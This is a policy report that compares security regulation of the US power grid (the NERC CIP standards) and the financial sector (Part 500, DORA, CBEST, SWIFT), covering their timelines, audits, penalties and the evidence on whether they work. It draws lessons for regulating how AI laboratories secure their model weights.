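The CIP standards sort computer systems into three tiers by how much their loss, compromise or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2022) explains that the top two tiers have defined thresholds and that the low tier contains everything else. In a filing on the standards' paperwork, FERC (2026) notes that most of the standards apply only to the top two tiers, while low-impact systems have a separate, shorter set of technical controls.

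| Tier | Main duties | Monitoring inside the network, under the new CIP-015 standards |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | A defended network perimeter, detection of malicious code, regular patching, records of every change, staff training | Required for all systems |
| Medium impact | Largely the same | Required for systems that can be reached from outside their perimeter |
| Low impact | A plan for responding to incidents and basic access controls; a new version adds checks on remote users and detection of malicious traffic | Not required |

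Most grid systems are in the low tier, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Sorting systems into tiers lets companies spend the most where a failure would do the most harm. A rule for weights could sort models similarly, but it would also have to cover the lesser systems connected to the most dangerous models, since an attacker can start with those systems.

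### Nearly eleven years for one rule

AI changes quickly, so a regulator's speed matters. The grid's response to the SolarWinds breach shows how long a new rule can take. On December 13, 2020, the security firm FireEye identified a campaign that hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management program. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The updates carried a genuine SolarWinds certificate, so customers had no reason to suspect them, and defenses at the edge of their networks did not stop them.

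The CIP standards required some utilities to monitor traffic at the edge of their protected networks, but required none to monitor traffic inside them. FERC concluded that an intruder who got in could move between devices with little chance of detection, and it set out to require internal monitoring.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | FireEye identifies the SolarWinds campaign | |
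| January 2022 | FERC proposes a rule on monitoring inside networks | 13 |
| January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write it | 12 |
| June 2024 | NERC submits the standard, CIP-015-1 | 17 |
| July 2025 | FERC publishes its approval and orders a broader version | 13 |
| October 2028 | The first duties take effect, at control centers | 39 |
| October 2031 | The broader version, CIP-015-2, applies in full | 36 |

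In 2023 FERC ordered utilities to monitor their "CIP-networked environment" but didn't define the term, which added to the delay. NERC took it to mean the area inside the electronic perimeter. FERC had also meant the systems that control access to that area, such as firewalls and the servers that run door-badge systems, because an attacker who takes one over can enter as a trusted user. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) records that NERC accepted the extension but the utilities' trade associations opposed it. They cited limited budgets and staff and the likelihood of many false alarms, and suggested a feasibility study instead. FERC overruled them, and under the final schedule utilities must start monitoring the access systems a year after they start monitoring the networks those systems protect.

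Installation accounts for more of the delay than the industry ballot. NERC took 17 months to produce the first version, while utilities will have more than six years after its approval to install everything. Thirteen of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed pointed out that power equipment has to run around the clock, so engineers must plan every change carefully. Frontier laboratories have far fewer sites and could probably comply sooner, although shielded buildings and new chips would also take years.

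Even without counting installation, the process took about four and a half years from the breach to an approved standard. At that pace, a theft of weights discovered in December 2026 would lead to an approved rule in mid-2031, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be ready to defend against the strongest states. The process can go faster. FERC set a one-year deadline for drafting CIP-015-2, which was approved less than 14 months after the project started.

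It can also go much slower. Virtualization, a common technique in data centers, lets one physical computer work as several separate ones. NERC began adapting the CIP standards to it in 2016, and FERC approved the results in March 2026. The 11 revised standards take effect in July 2028, though companies may adopt them early, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies.

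Utilities were free to monitor their internal networks before a rule required it, and NERC published guidance on doing so in 2021. Yet Dragos, which sells such monitoring, found adequate monitoring in only 46 percent of the industrial sites it assessed. Its customers may not be typical, but the figure suggests that voluntary adoption left many sites without adequate monitoring.

### What people in the industry think

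Sahin and colleagues' study is the most detailed recent account of how the standards work in practice. Between May and July 2024, they interviewed 22 American professionals, who had worked with the standards for 15 years on average. Each interview lasted about an hour. Nineteen participants had helped put the standards into practice, eleven had helped draft them and eight had audited companies. Many had done more than one of these jobs. Two researchers independently sorted the answers by theme.

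The numbers are counts of the people who raised each point, and they are a poor guide to how common or serious a problem is. The interviews focused on difficulties, and most participants had had to comply with the standards. Even so, all 22 said the standards gave the industry a baseline of security.

Much of the disagreement was about how detailed a standard should be. A prescriptive standard specifies which measures a company must take, while an outcome-based one sets the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Nineteen participants considered most CIP standards very prescriptive, and eight thought this necessary so that utilities and auditors would understand the requirements the same way. But 16 warned that detailed rules become outdated and can then make systems less secure. For example, the standards require passwords to mix several types of characters, which rules out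 the long, simple passphrases that security specialists now prefer.

Newer CIP standards are more often outcome-based, and 14 participants said these could be hard for utilities to follow. The rule on suppliers, for instance, requires a plan for managing risk but gives little guidance on what to put in it. Seven said that small utilities need step-by-step instructions, while large ones can benefit from the freedom. Frontier laboratories are more like large utilities in this respect, which favors outcome-based rules for weights. But six participants found that such rules make audits longer and more contentious, because an auditor may interpret the wording differently from the company. That problem would be worse for weights, because an auditor would have to judge whether a laboratory could stop a foreign intelligence service, which is far less clear-cut than checking the length of a password.

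Fourteen participants complained that the standards tolerate no errors. A company that installs 99.9 percent of its patches on time has still broken the rules and must report the one it missed. Ten wanted regulators to judge a company's security as a whole instead of penalizing every small lapse.

Everyone said preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. One consultant recalled a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the effort outweighed the security gained. Nine described mock audits, in which employees rehearse their answers. Sixteen said some auditors had a background in office computing and did not understand power equipment, so utilities had to spend part of the audit teaching them. Auditors of AI laboratories would need even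 rarer knowledge, and the laboratories would compete to hire the same people.

Seventeen participants considered the drafting process slow because so many companies have to agree. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and seven participants said this causes delays. Six worried that utilities send people they can spare instead of their best experts, and six said vendors had too many seats compared with utilities. Four described conflicts of interest. One drafter said people from small utilities had joined drafting teams just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard.

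Sahin and colleagues recommend making the desired outcomes binding and the detailed instructions optional, so a company could use another method that achieved the same security. They also suggest expert panels that could issue interim guidance between full revisions of the standards. Both ideas would suit model weights. A law could define the attacker that a laboratory must be able to stop, and engineers could keep updating a recommended design, such as a later version of the SL5 draft, without waiting for the law to change.

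### Whether the grid is safer

Nobody has measured how much the CIP standards reduce the risk of a successful attack. Ladendorff interviewed experts in implementing the standards and identified nine themes in their answers, including that the standards had made the grid more reliable and that fines had influenced how companies implemented them. But the experts also reported that companies cared more about compliance than about securing their equipment, and that some had removed equipment to avoid the requirements and their cost.

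These are opinions from people who worked on the standards, so they are stronger evidence about how companies behaved than about reliability. Removing equipment can also improve security if it leaves attackers fewer ways in. A laboratory that deleted spare copies of its weights to escape a rule would still serve the rule's purpose, but moving the weights to a system the rule did not cover would defeat it.

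In its assessment of its own work from 2019 to 2023, NERC describes grid performance as "high and improving". But grid performance depends on much more than cybersecurity, and in its 2025 reliability report NERC attributes the most severe outages of 2024 mainly to extreme weather. A year with few storms could therefore look like a success for the regulator even if hackers had broken into several utilities.

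The number of reported attacks is also hard to interpret. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cybersecurity incident for 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025* (2026). RTO Insider had reported three attempted intrusions for 2024. Yet Dragos says that a group it calls Kamacite systematically probed operators' control screens, meters and remote connections in the United States between March and July 2025.

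Underreporting may explain part of the difference. All 22 participants in Sahin and colleagues' study said it was unclear which incidents utilities had to report. One noted that a utility may face hundreds or thousands of attempted intrusions a day, so it could report a lot of noise or nothing at all. Eight said that utilities hesitate to report because they do not trust the agencies or do not know what will happen afterward.

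Even if hackers had never caused an American blackout, that would show little about whether the standards work. Attacks that turn off the power are rare everywhere. Dragos cites outages in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but a country could go many years without one whatever its rules. A foreign state that has broken into a utility may also prefer to keep its access for a future conflict. And because engineers design the grid to survive the worst single failure, an attack on one facility might not cause a noticeable outage.

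Outages would be even less useful for judging a rule on weight security, because stealing weights doesn't cause one. A regulator would have to test the defenses directly, for example by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal a harmless file from the systems that store the weights.

### What the standards missed

The first version of the CIP standards let companies decide which of their assets were critical. In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31 percent of the companies that responded had identified even one critical asset (Assante, 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). The figure was 29 percent for owners and operators of power plants and under 63 percent for owners of transmission lines.

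Some of this was expected, since many small companies own nothing that could affect the wider grid. FERC (2009) cautioned in a letter that the survey gave small owners the same weight as large ones, so nobody could tell how much of the country's generating capacity the 29 percent represented. FERC still called the problem serious.

Assante thought companies were judging what was critical in the wrong way. Engineers were used to planning for one piece of equipment failing by chance, but an attacker could manipulate many devices at once, and could misuse equipment as well as disable it. Assante also recommended that companies assume everything was critical until they could rule it out, whereas they seemed to be adding equipment to the list only when they had a reason to.

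The current standards give companies less discretion because they set thresholds for the high and medium tiers and put everything else in the low tier. Anyone writing a rule for weights would face a similar choice, since laboratories now largely decide which models need stronger protection. Regulators could follow Assante's approach and treat every frontier model, and every machine that can reach its weights, as covered until the company showed otherwise.

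Low-impact systems became the next weak point. FERC acknowledges that a coordinated attack on many of them could do more harm than their individual ratings reflect. In December 2024 NERC proposed extra controls for these systems, covering remote users and malicious traffic, and FERC approved the controls in March 2026.

Tammer Haddad, a member of the public, commented that the proposal would require companies to detect attacks on these systems but not to respond to them. Haddad cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, as evidence that intruders can then stay in a network and spread. FERC declined to add a duty to respond. It noted that companies already need response plans for low-impact systems and encouraged NERC to develop further guidance.

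Dragos says a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, maintains long-term access to American electricity and telecommunications networks and collects maps and operating data that could support a later attack. This kind of intrusion resembles a theft of model weights more closely than a blackout does.

The federal law behind the standards excludes facilities used for local distribution, so hackers could break into the network that delivers a town's electricity without touching anything the law covers. The state AI laws have a similar gap, because a company too small to be subject to most of their duties could hold weights as dangerous as a larger company's.

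## Mandatory security standards in finance

Most people who attack a bank want to steal something from it. In this respect, banks resemble AI laboratories more closely than power companies do. Some of those attackers work for states. Regulators and the industry have tried to make financial firms protect themselves by sending in examiners, writing detailed rules that executives must certify their firms follow, staging realistic attacks, and threatening to cut careless firms off from a payment network.

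### Examiners inside the banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required American regulators to set safeguards for customers' financial information. The resulting guidelines require a bank to have a written security program approved by its board, assess its risks, test its main controls and oversee its suppliers. *Assessing the influence of cybersecurity threats and risks*, a 2025 literature review, adds that banks must update these measures regularly.

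The guidelines leave much of the detail to examiners, who review a bank's security over the year and can tell it to fix a weakness without going to court or publishing anything. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) describes its role as a mix of regulation, guidance, examination, monitoring and collecting data on incidents.

Bank supervision takes a lot of people. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, reported more than 3,000 examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and over 2,300 at the Federal Reserve. It says the largest banks each deal with hundreds of examiners, some of them based on site, and have a dozen or more examinations under way at any time. Those examiners cover lending and much else besides security, so a supervisor for a handful of AI laboratories could be far smaller.

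Continuous supervision suits a standard that is hard to write down. A power company may learn only at an audit that the auditor reads a rule differently, whereas a bank can settle questions of interpretation with its examiners as they come up. But this supervision is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the supervisors are strict.

Supervisors can also fall behind. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the procedures for examining technology at community banks were out of date. Staff said that changes could be slow because several agencies share the procedures. *Spotting Cyber Risk before It Strikes* (Ratnadiwakara and Baker, 2026) notes that there is still no standard measure of how vulnerable a bank is to a future cyber incident, and offers a forecasting model to fill the gap.

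A regulator that collects banks' secrets during examinations becomes a target itself. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed emails containing sensitive information about the condition of banks. Independent Banker, a trade magazine, warns that sending files to regulators by portal or encrypted email carries significant risks, and reports that three federal agencies have agreed on a new approach to handling such data. An examiner of AI laboratories would do better to inspect the defenses on site and never hold a copy of the weights.

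### New York's Part 500

New York's Department of Financial Services took a more prescriptive approach with its Part 500 regulation, which it finalized in February 2017. Fortune's *Here's When New York State's Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect* (2017) reported that the regulation set minimum standards for banks and insurers and required them to report breaches. The same department will house the state's new AI office, so Part 500 is a plausible model for what that office might ask for.

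The department softened its first draft of the rule after companies objected that it ignored differences in risk and that some demands, such as assessing every service provider every year, were unworkable. According to Kosseff, a legal scholar, the department accepted many of these points in December 2016, and the American Insurance Association then praised the new version. The final rule still required more specific controls, in more areas, than earlier regulations and the federal examiners' handbook, according to the Westlaw Journal (2019).

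Open Security Architecture's *23 NYCRR Part 500* lists the main requirements of New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms, including a chief information security officer, penetration tests (in which hired hackers look for ways in), limits on access, multi-factor authentication, monitoring and a plan for incidents. Firms have 72 hours to notify the state's Department of Financial Services of an incident. The department regulates more than 3,000 institutions with over $9.7 trillion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*. The smallest institutions are exempt from parts of the rule.

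A major revision of New York's DFS cybersecurity regulation in November 2023 added duties in stages over two years, with extra ones for the largest firms. *New York DFS Cybersecurity Regulation Outlines Actions with High ROI*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, describes the stage that began in November 2024, which covered governance, encryption and incident response.

Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* explains that firms have had to certify their compliance every year from the start. Since the revision, the highest-ranking executive and the security chief must both sign. If the firm fell materially short, they must instead acknowledge it and give a timetable for fixing the problems. Collecting the signatures takes little effort, and it makes it harder for a chief executive to claim later not to have known about a problem.

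Certification works best for things an executive can check. The head of an AI laboratory could honestly certify that two people approve every transfer of the weights, but not that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal them. No published evaluation isolates Part 500's effect on breaches. The rule applied to nearly every financial firm in the state at about the same time, and many already answered to federal examiners, so there is no obvious group to compare them with.

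### Staged attacks in Britain and the European Union

The Bank of England took a different approach in 2014 with CBEST, a scheme for testing important financial firms by attacking them. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the firms that supervisors select to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

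A test under DORA runs roughly like this:

1. The firm and its supervisor agree which critical functions to test.
2. An outside intelligence company studies who would want to attack the firm and how, and writes scenarios based on real groups.
3. A team of hired attackers tries those scenarios on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the firm know.
4. The attackers and defenders go over what happened, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

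Testing live systems can cause damage, so the few insiders who know about the exercise can stop it. Live testing has the advantage of covering staff and their reactions as well as equipment, so a firm with impressive written policies can still fail.

The Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST results repeatedly report the same basic problems: weak passwords, overly broad access, unpatched or badly configured systems, poor monitoring, and staff who fall for deception. Different firms take part each year and the summaries don't follow any one firm over time, so this repetition doesn't show that the tests fail to improve security. But hired attackers still find ordinary ways into rich, closely supervised companies. AI laboratories, which are younger and growing faster, very likely have similar gaps.

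Of the four mechanisms, this one transfers most directly to model weights, since testers could try to steal a harmless file instead. The result would be more informative than a certificate, but passing would not prove that the weights were safe from a state. Twelve weeks of work by a small professional team is closest to RAND's OC3, and hired testers can't threaten an employee's family or spend years placing an agent.

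Besides testing, DORA makes a firm's management responsible for technology risk, requires reports of major incidents, and sets rules for contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities can also oversee the most important suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they designated 19 for this oversight, including the big American cloud companies. An AI security law would need similar oversight of suppliers, because laboratories often keep weights in data centers that other companies own. DORA is too new for anyone to know whether it has reduced successful attacks.

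### Rules imposed by contract

Private companies set some of finance's mandatory security standards. The major card networks created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004 for firms that handle card data. It has 12 main requirements, including encryption, access limits and regular testing. The networks require the banks that process card payments to follow the standard, and those banks require the same of shops. A shop that refuses to comply can face financial penalties and eventually lose the ability to take cards.

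Compliance has been patchy all the same. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 27.9 percent of the organizations it checked in 2019 were keeping up every requirement between their yearly validations. Heartland Payment Systems and the retailer Target had both passed assessments before losing tens of millions of card numbers, in 2008 and 2013. The card industry's usual answer is that no breached company has turned out to be fully compliant at the time. That may be true, but investigators who look hard after a breach will nearly always find some lapse, so it says little about how well the standard works. (Whether the assessors themselves are reliable is a question about audits.)

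Private rules of this kind depend on a company that can shut out firms that don't comply. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), rates an industry-led certification scheme for AI laboratories as medium-low on both security and likely compliance, because joining would be voluntary. Card networks can enforce their rules because a shop needs them more than they need any one shop. The nearest equivalents in AI are cloud companies and chip suppliers. But some cloud companies have large investments in the laboratories, and Google is a laboratory itself, so they would have a conflict of interest as enforcers.

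### The Bangladesh Bank theft

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative, runs the network that more than 11,000 institutions use to send each other payment instructions. It carries the messages but does not hold the money. In early 2016, each member was largely responsible for securing its own connection.

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it instructions through SWIFT. According to a criminal complaint that American prosecutors filed in 2018, attackers emailed Bangladesh Bank's staff in early 2015, posing as a job applicant, and had access to its network by March. They took most of a year to reach the computers connected to SWIFT. Those computers were poorly protected. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 network switches.

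On the evening of Thursday, February 4, 2016, after staff had gone home, the attackers sent 35 payment instructions worth about $951 million. The messages looked genuine to SWIFT and the New York Fed because they came from the bank's own system with valid credentials. Malware deleted the records and disabled the printer that normally produced a paper copy. The timing also helped the attackers, because Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, New York was closed by the time staff understood what had happened, and the following Monday was a holiday in Manila, where most of the money had gone.

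The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, for $101 million. One sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but a bank handling the transfer asked about the attackers' misspelling of "foundation", and the money came back. The other four put $81 million into accounts under false names at a bank branch in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos. A casino agent later returned about $15 million.

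The rest was saved by luck. The branch was on Jupiter Street, and Reuters reported that "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company on a sanctions list, which prompted a closer look at the remaining instructions.

The 2018 complaint charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer, as part of a team working for the North Korean government. In 2021 prosecutors charged two more men and described all three as members of a military intelligence agency that had tried to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks around the world. None of them has stood trial, but the evidence for North Korea's role is strong, which makes this the clearest public case of a state beating the security of a financial institution. The state did not need its best techniques, and basic measures at about RAND's SL2 would have made the theft considerably harder.

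SWIFT announced its Customer Security Programme in May 2016 and published the requirements the next year. The first version had 16 mandatory controls. Members had to separate their SWIFT computers from the rest of their networks, restrict administrators' access, use multi-factor authentication and watch for unusual activity. They had to report on their own compliance by the end of 2017 and every year after. SWIFT can report noncompliant members to their supervisors, and members can ask to see each other's reports before doing business. SWIFT later added a requirement for independent assessment because members' reports on themselves could be mistaken or dishonest.

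Thefts through banks' SWIFT connections continued, but the known losses were smaller. In October 2017 attackers tried to move about $60 million out of Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, which got nearly all of it back. In January 2018 attackers tried and failed to take $110 million from Bancomext, a Mexican state bank. Banco de Chile lost about $10 million that May. SWIFT reported in 2019 that a typical fraudulent payment had dropped from $10 million or more to between $250,000 and $2 million.

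The new controls probably helped, but no one can say how much. Banks everywhere had read about the Bangladesh Bank theft and would have tightened security anyway. SWIFT's rules applied to all members at once, so there was no comparison group. The attackers may have kept payments smaller to avoid attention, and they also found easier targets. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, more than 18 times what they got from Bangladesh Bank.

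### What the outcome studies measure

The best evidence that oversight changes behavior comes from a cyber stress test that the ECB announced in March 2023 and ran in 2024. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studies the test using confidential data on 96 large euro-area banks. The ECB tested whether banks could recover after an attack had disabled their critical systems. All 109 banks in the exercise answered a 395-item questionnaire, and 28 also had to show inspectors that they could restore systems from backups. Banks could not fail the test, the ECB published no individual results, and a poor showing did not automatically raise a bank's capital requirements.

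Abidi and colleagues estimated what each bank should have been spending on security, given its size, finances and risks. They called the half that spent least relative to this estimate in 2020 and 2021 "laggards". They then compared how spending changed at the laggards and at the other banks, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. After the announcement, laggards' spending rose by 81 percent relative to that of the other banks.

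The simple averages, before statistical adjustment, show how much less clear the effect on security was.

| Change from 2019–2021 to 2023–2024 | Laggards | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | +100% | +15% |
| Successful attacks | −24% | −3% |
| Losses from attacks | −34% | −67% |
| Time to detect an incident | +11% | −26% |
| Time to recover | +42% | +56% |

None of the differences in the bottom four rows is statistically significant. With so few banks and such uneven losses, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, and new equipment takes time to have an effect. But the 81 percent figure is not proof that the banks became safer.

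Part of the rise in spending may be a return to normal, because Abidi and colleagues chose the laggards for their unusually low spending. However, they found no significant difference in the two groups' earlier trends. DORA may also have contributed, since it became law two months before the announcement and the banks that had done least had the most work ahead of them. Abidi and colleagues tested several other explanations and still attribute the increase to the stress test.

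Two further results matter for AI. Almost all of the response came from the banks furthest behind, and among these, only the ones that faced intensive follow-up from supervisors showed a clear increase. Supervisors presumably pressed hardest where they found the worst problems, so this isn't a clean experiment either. Still, the results suggest that a questionnaire achieves little unless someone competent reads the answers and asks follow-up questions.

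Other studies cover more firms but deal less with regulation. In *The drivers of cyber risk*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2022) analyzed 3,705 incidents at American companies. Finance had the most incidents, but they cost less on average than those in other sectors. After removing extreme cases, Aldasoro and colleagues put a financial firm's yearly losses at about 0.03 percent of revenue, compared with 0.06 percent for all sectors.

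They think this is "likely due to the effects of regulation and higher investment", but they never measured regulation, and the abstract of an earlier version credited only investment in security. They found that when a sector spent an extra 1 percent of its revenue on information technology, the cost of an incident was about 34 percent lower the next year. That result is only weakly significant and covers all technology spending, not just security. An extra 1 percent would also be a big increase for financial firms, which were spending about 6 percent of revenue.

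*Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector* (Aldasoro, 2023) comes closer to testing supervision and finds that stronger supervision is associated with lower operational losses. Those losses come from fraud, mistakes and legal penalties as well as cyberattacks, and the measure of supervision reflects factors such as capital rules and the supervisor's independence. The finding is evidence that well-supervised banks are better run, which may or may not extend to their computer security.

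The International Monetary Fund's April 2024 chapter on cyber risk has the broadest coverage. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues followed 16,945 firms in 42 countries from 2014 to 2022 and found fewer incidents where cyber laws were more developed. Their index counts laws on electronic transactions, consumer protection, privacy and cybercrime, so it doesn't test the effect of bank rules. *Banking system stability* (2025) finds that cybercrime laws have a stronger effect on banks' financial stability when they hold banks accountable for their own security, but a financially stable bank can still lose data.

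None of these studies fully separates the effect of regulation from two other advantages that banks have. The first is money. JPMorgan Chase alone spends $15 billion a year on technology and employs 62,000 technologists, according to the IMF chapter. The second is that banks often bear the cost of fraud themselves, so they would buy a good deal of security even if no rule required it. An AI laboratory may be rich, but it would bear less of the harm from a theft, so rules might matter more for laboratories than for banks, though the evidence from finance doesn't show how much more.

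### Why banks can live with theft

Banks plan on some attacks succeeding. They can freeze or reverse a payment if they catch it in time, as happened with the $20 million in Sri Lanka, and they can cancel a stolen card within minutes. They also hold capital against losses, and 83 percent of the banks in Abidi and colleagues' sample had cyber insurance by 2023–2024. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research showing that 12 of the most important American financial institutions had enough liquid assets to cover the withdrawals an extreme cyberattack might trigger.

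Central banks can also help limit the damage from a cyberattack. Kotidis and Schreft's *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* examines an attack that disabled a technology supplier to American banks for several days. The Federal Reserve gave the affected banks extra time to send their payments, but they still sent fewer than usual, which left other banks short of money.

Insurance could compensate a laboratory for stolen weights but would not get the copy back, so the parts of financial regulation most worth borrowing are those that help prevent theft. The ECB's stress test deliberately measured recovery instead of prevention, and a laboratory could do very well on such a test even after a foreign state had copied its weights. CBEST-style attacks and SWIFT's controls are more useful because they address whether an intruder can get in.

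In finance, the closest parallel to the theft of model weights is the theft of data. In 2017 intruders copied the personal records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company. They got in through a software flaw whose fix had been available for about two months. Equifax did not notice for 76 days, partly because an expired certificate had stopped a monitoring device from inspecting encrypted traffic. The company could pay for credit monitoring but could not get the records back. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the theft.

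Equifax had a legal duty under Gramm-Leach-Bliley to safeguard that data. The Federal Trade Commission enforced the duty, but without the regular examinations that bank supervisors conduct. Such examinations might have caught the missing update, but they don't guarantee security. Capital One, a bank with federal examiners, lost data on about 100 million Americans in 2019 through a badly configured firewall.

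## Audits and penalties

In both the power grid and banking, companies fix most security failings without being fined. Regulators reserve large penalties for companies that let problems accumulate, and even those penalties have been tiny relative to the companies' revenue.

### From a violation to a settlement on the grid

Power companies report most of their own violations. In 2016, the companies that ReliabilityFirst oversees in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Great Lakes states disclosed 153 violations of the CIP standards, and auditors found another 32 (Behr, *Cyber audits show compliance is up, but so is complacency*, 2017). An approaching audit can prompt a company to look for violations. One company found ten while preparing for an audit and reported all of them, according to a settlement that NERC (2019) filed with FERC.

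A case then goes through several steps, most of which appear in *Violation Trends and Compliance Enforcement Updates*, a set of slides from a regional enforcement team:

1. The regional body establishes what happened and rates the risk to the grid.
2. It reviews the company's plan for fixing the problem.
3. It looks at the company's record and decides how to handle the case. It can close a low-risk case without a penalty, while a serious one usually leads to a negotiated settlement.
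4. A committee of NERC's board approves the settlement, and NERC files it with FERC, which can review the penalty.

FERC can also bring a case itself. A company that disputes the penalty can choose an agency hearing, or let FERC set the amount and then refuse to pay. FERC must then sue in federal court, where the judge considers the facts and the law afresh, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication.

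Most violations do not lead to a penalty. NERC has two penalty-free tracks for the less serious ones, and it reported that a review of these tracks found no problems, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025). Five of the security standards alone accounted for more than 800 cases in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

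Regulators can deny leniency even when a violation poses little risk. In one case that NERC (2019) published, auditors found that a company had deliberately gone two years without updating its list of the systems the rules covered. The regional body rated the risk as minimal but refused to treat the case as a routine exception.

### What violators pay

The law lets FERC impose penalties of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, a limit that dates from 2025. Federal agencies normally raise their maximum penalties every year. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that they could not do so for 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the inflation figures they needed.

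Actual penalties are much lower. The examples below include some of the largest that have become public.

| Company | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company in the Northeast | 2019 | $0 |
| Another unnamed company in the Northeast | 2019 | $10,000 |
| Unnamed company in ReliabilityFirst's region | 2019 | $115,000 |
| DTE | 2016 | $1.7 million for 36 violations |
| Unnamed company, widely believed to be PG&E | 2018 | $2.7 million |
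| Unnamed company, reportedly Duke Energy | 2019 | $10 million for 127 violations |

The first three come from settlement lists that NERC (2019) published, including *A-2 Public CIP* (2019). The law firm Willkie (2019) described the DTE case. NERC stopped publishing its security cases in 2020, so outsiders can't tell whether penalties have risen since.

The $10 million settlement was a record at the time and averaged about $79,000 per violation. SecurityWeek's *U.S. Energy Firm Fined $10 Million for Security Failures* reports that NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious. The company had left software patches uninstalled for months or years, set up firewalls incorrectly and let staff share passwords. NERC blamed poor oversight by managers, among other causes. Duke's revenue in 2018 was about $24.5 billion, so if the reports are right, the penalty was 0.04 percent of a year's revenue. At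 today's maximum, a single violation could cost more than $10 million in a week.

FERC seeks much larger sums for other offenses. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient to pay $1.1 billion in penalties and returned profits for alleged fraud in an electricity market, as Troutman Energy Report noted. Fraud produces a profit that a regulator can measure, but a missing patch or a stolen copy of a model may cause no visible loss. A regulator that scaled its penalties to proven harm would therefore rarely fine a laboratory much.

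### The Capital One case

An OCC bank examiner who finds a weakness normally describes it in a confidential report as a "matter requiring attention". The bank's board must commit to correcting it, and examiners later check that the bank has done so. If the bank delays, the OCC can issue a formal order, which it usually publishes, and can add a fine. The maximum fine is $12,567, $62,829 or $2,513,215 a day, depending on how serious the misconduct was, according to a summary of the OCC's *Notification of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025) on the website PolicyRisk. For a national bank, the highest of these maximums cannot exceed 1 percent of total assets.

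The Capital One case shows how much can go wrong before a regulator fines a company. In 2015 the bank failed to set up effective risk management when it moved its computing to the cloud. Its internal auditors missed "numerous weaknesses", according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020), and its board did not hold managers accountable for the weaknesses the auditors did report. In 2019 an attacker obtained the personal information of 106 million people. The following August the OCC (2020) fined the bank $80 million, citing its failure to assess the risks and to correct the deficiencies promptly. The Federal Reserve gave the parent company's board 90 days to submit a written improvement plan, Banking Dive reported.

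The fine was roughly 0.3 percent of Capital One's 2019 revenue of about $28.6 billion, or about one day's revenue, and came to about 75 cents for each person affected. Relative to revenue, it was still about seven times Duke's reported penalty. It was the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach or a failure to follow the OCC's security guidelines, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020). Those guidelines had been in force since 2001.

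Four years of OCC supervision did not prevent the breach, and outsiders cannot tell whether examiners had seen the problem before 2019 or how hard they had pressed the bank to fix it.

### What would deter a rich company

A company deciding whether to comply will consider both the size of a fine and the chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is the product of the two. If a regulator catches one violation in five, a $10 million fine should influence the decision about as much as a guaranteed cost of $2 million. A company that cares only about money will comply when the expected penalty exceeds what it saves by breaking the rule.

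In the Gordon-Loeb example, raising security spending to the level best for society costs the laboratory an extra $483 million and leaves it $330 million worse off after counting the losses it avoids. If a fine were certain, it would have to exceed $330 million to change the laboratory's decision. If the regulator had a one-in-four chance of catching the laboratory, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 billion. The state AI laws cap fines at $3 million per violation.

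Very large fines can make violations harder to detect. Grid regulators depend on companies to look for their own mistakes and report them, and a company might avoid looking if it could be fined a billion dollars for what it found. A regulator could impose small fines for lapses that a company reports and fixes quickly, and keep the heaviest penalties for concealment.

A company that pays a fine may still keep what it saved by neglecting security, unless it must also fix the problem. With a repair order, the company has only postponed the expense, so it has some reason not to neglect security even when the fine is small, provided that somebody checks the work.

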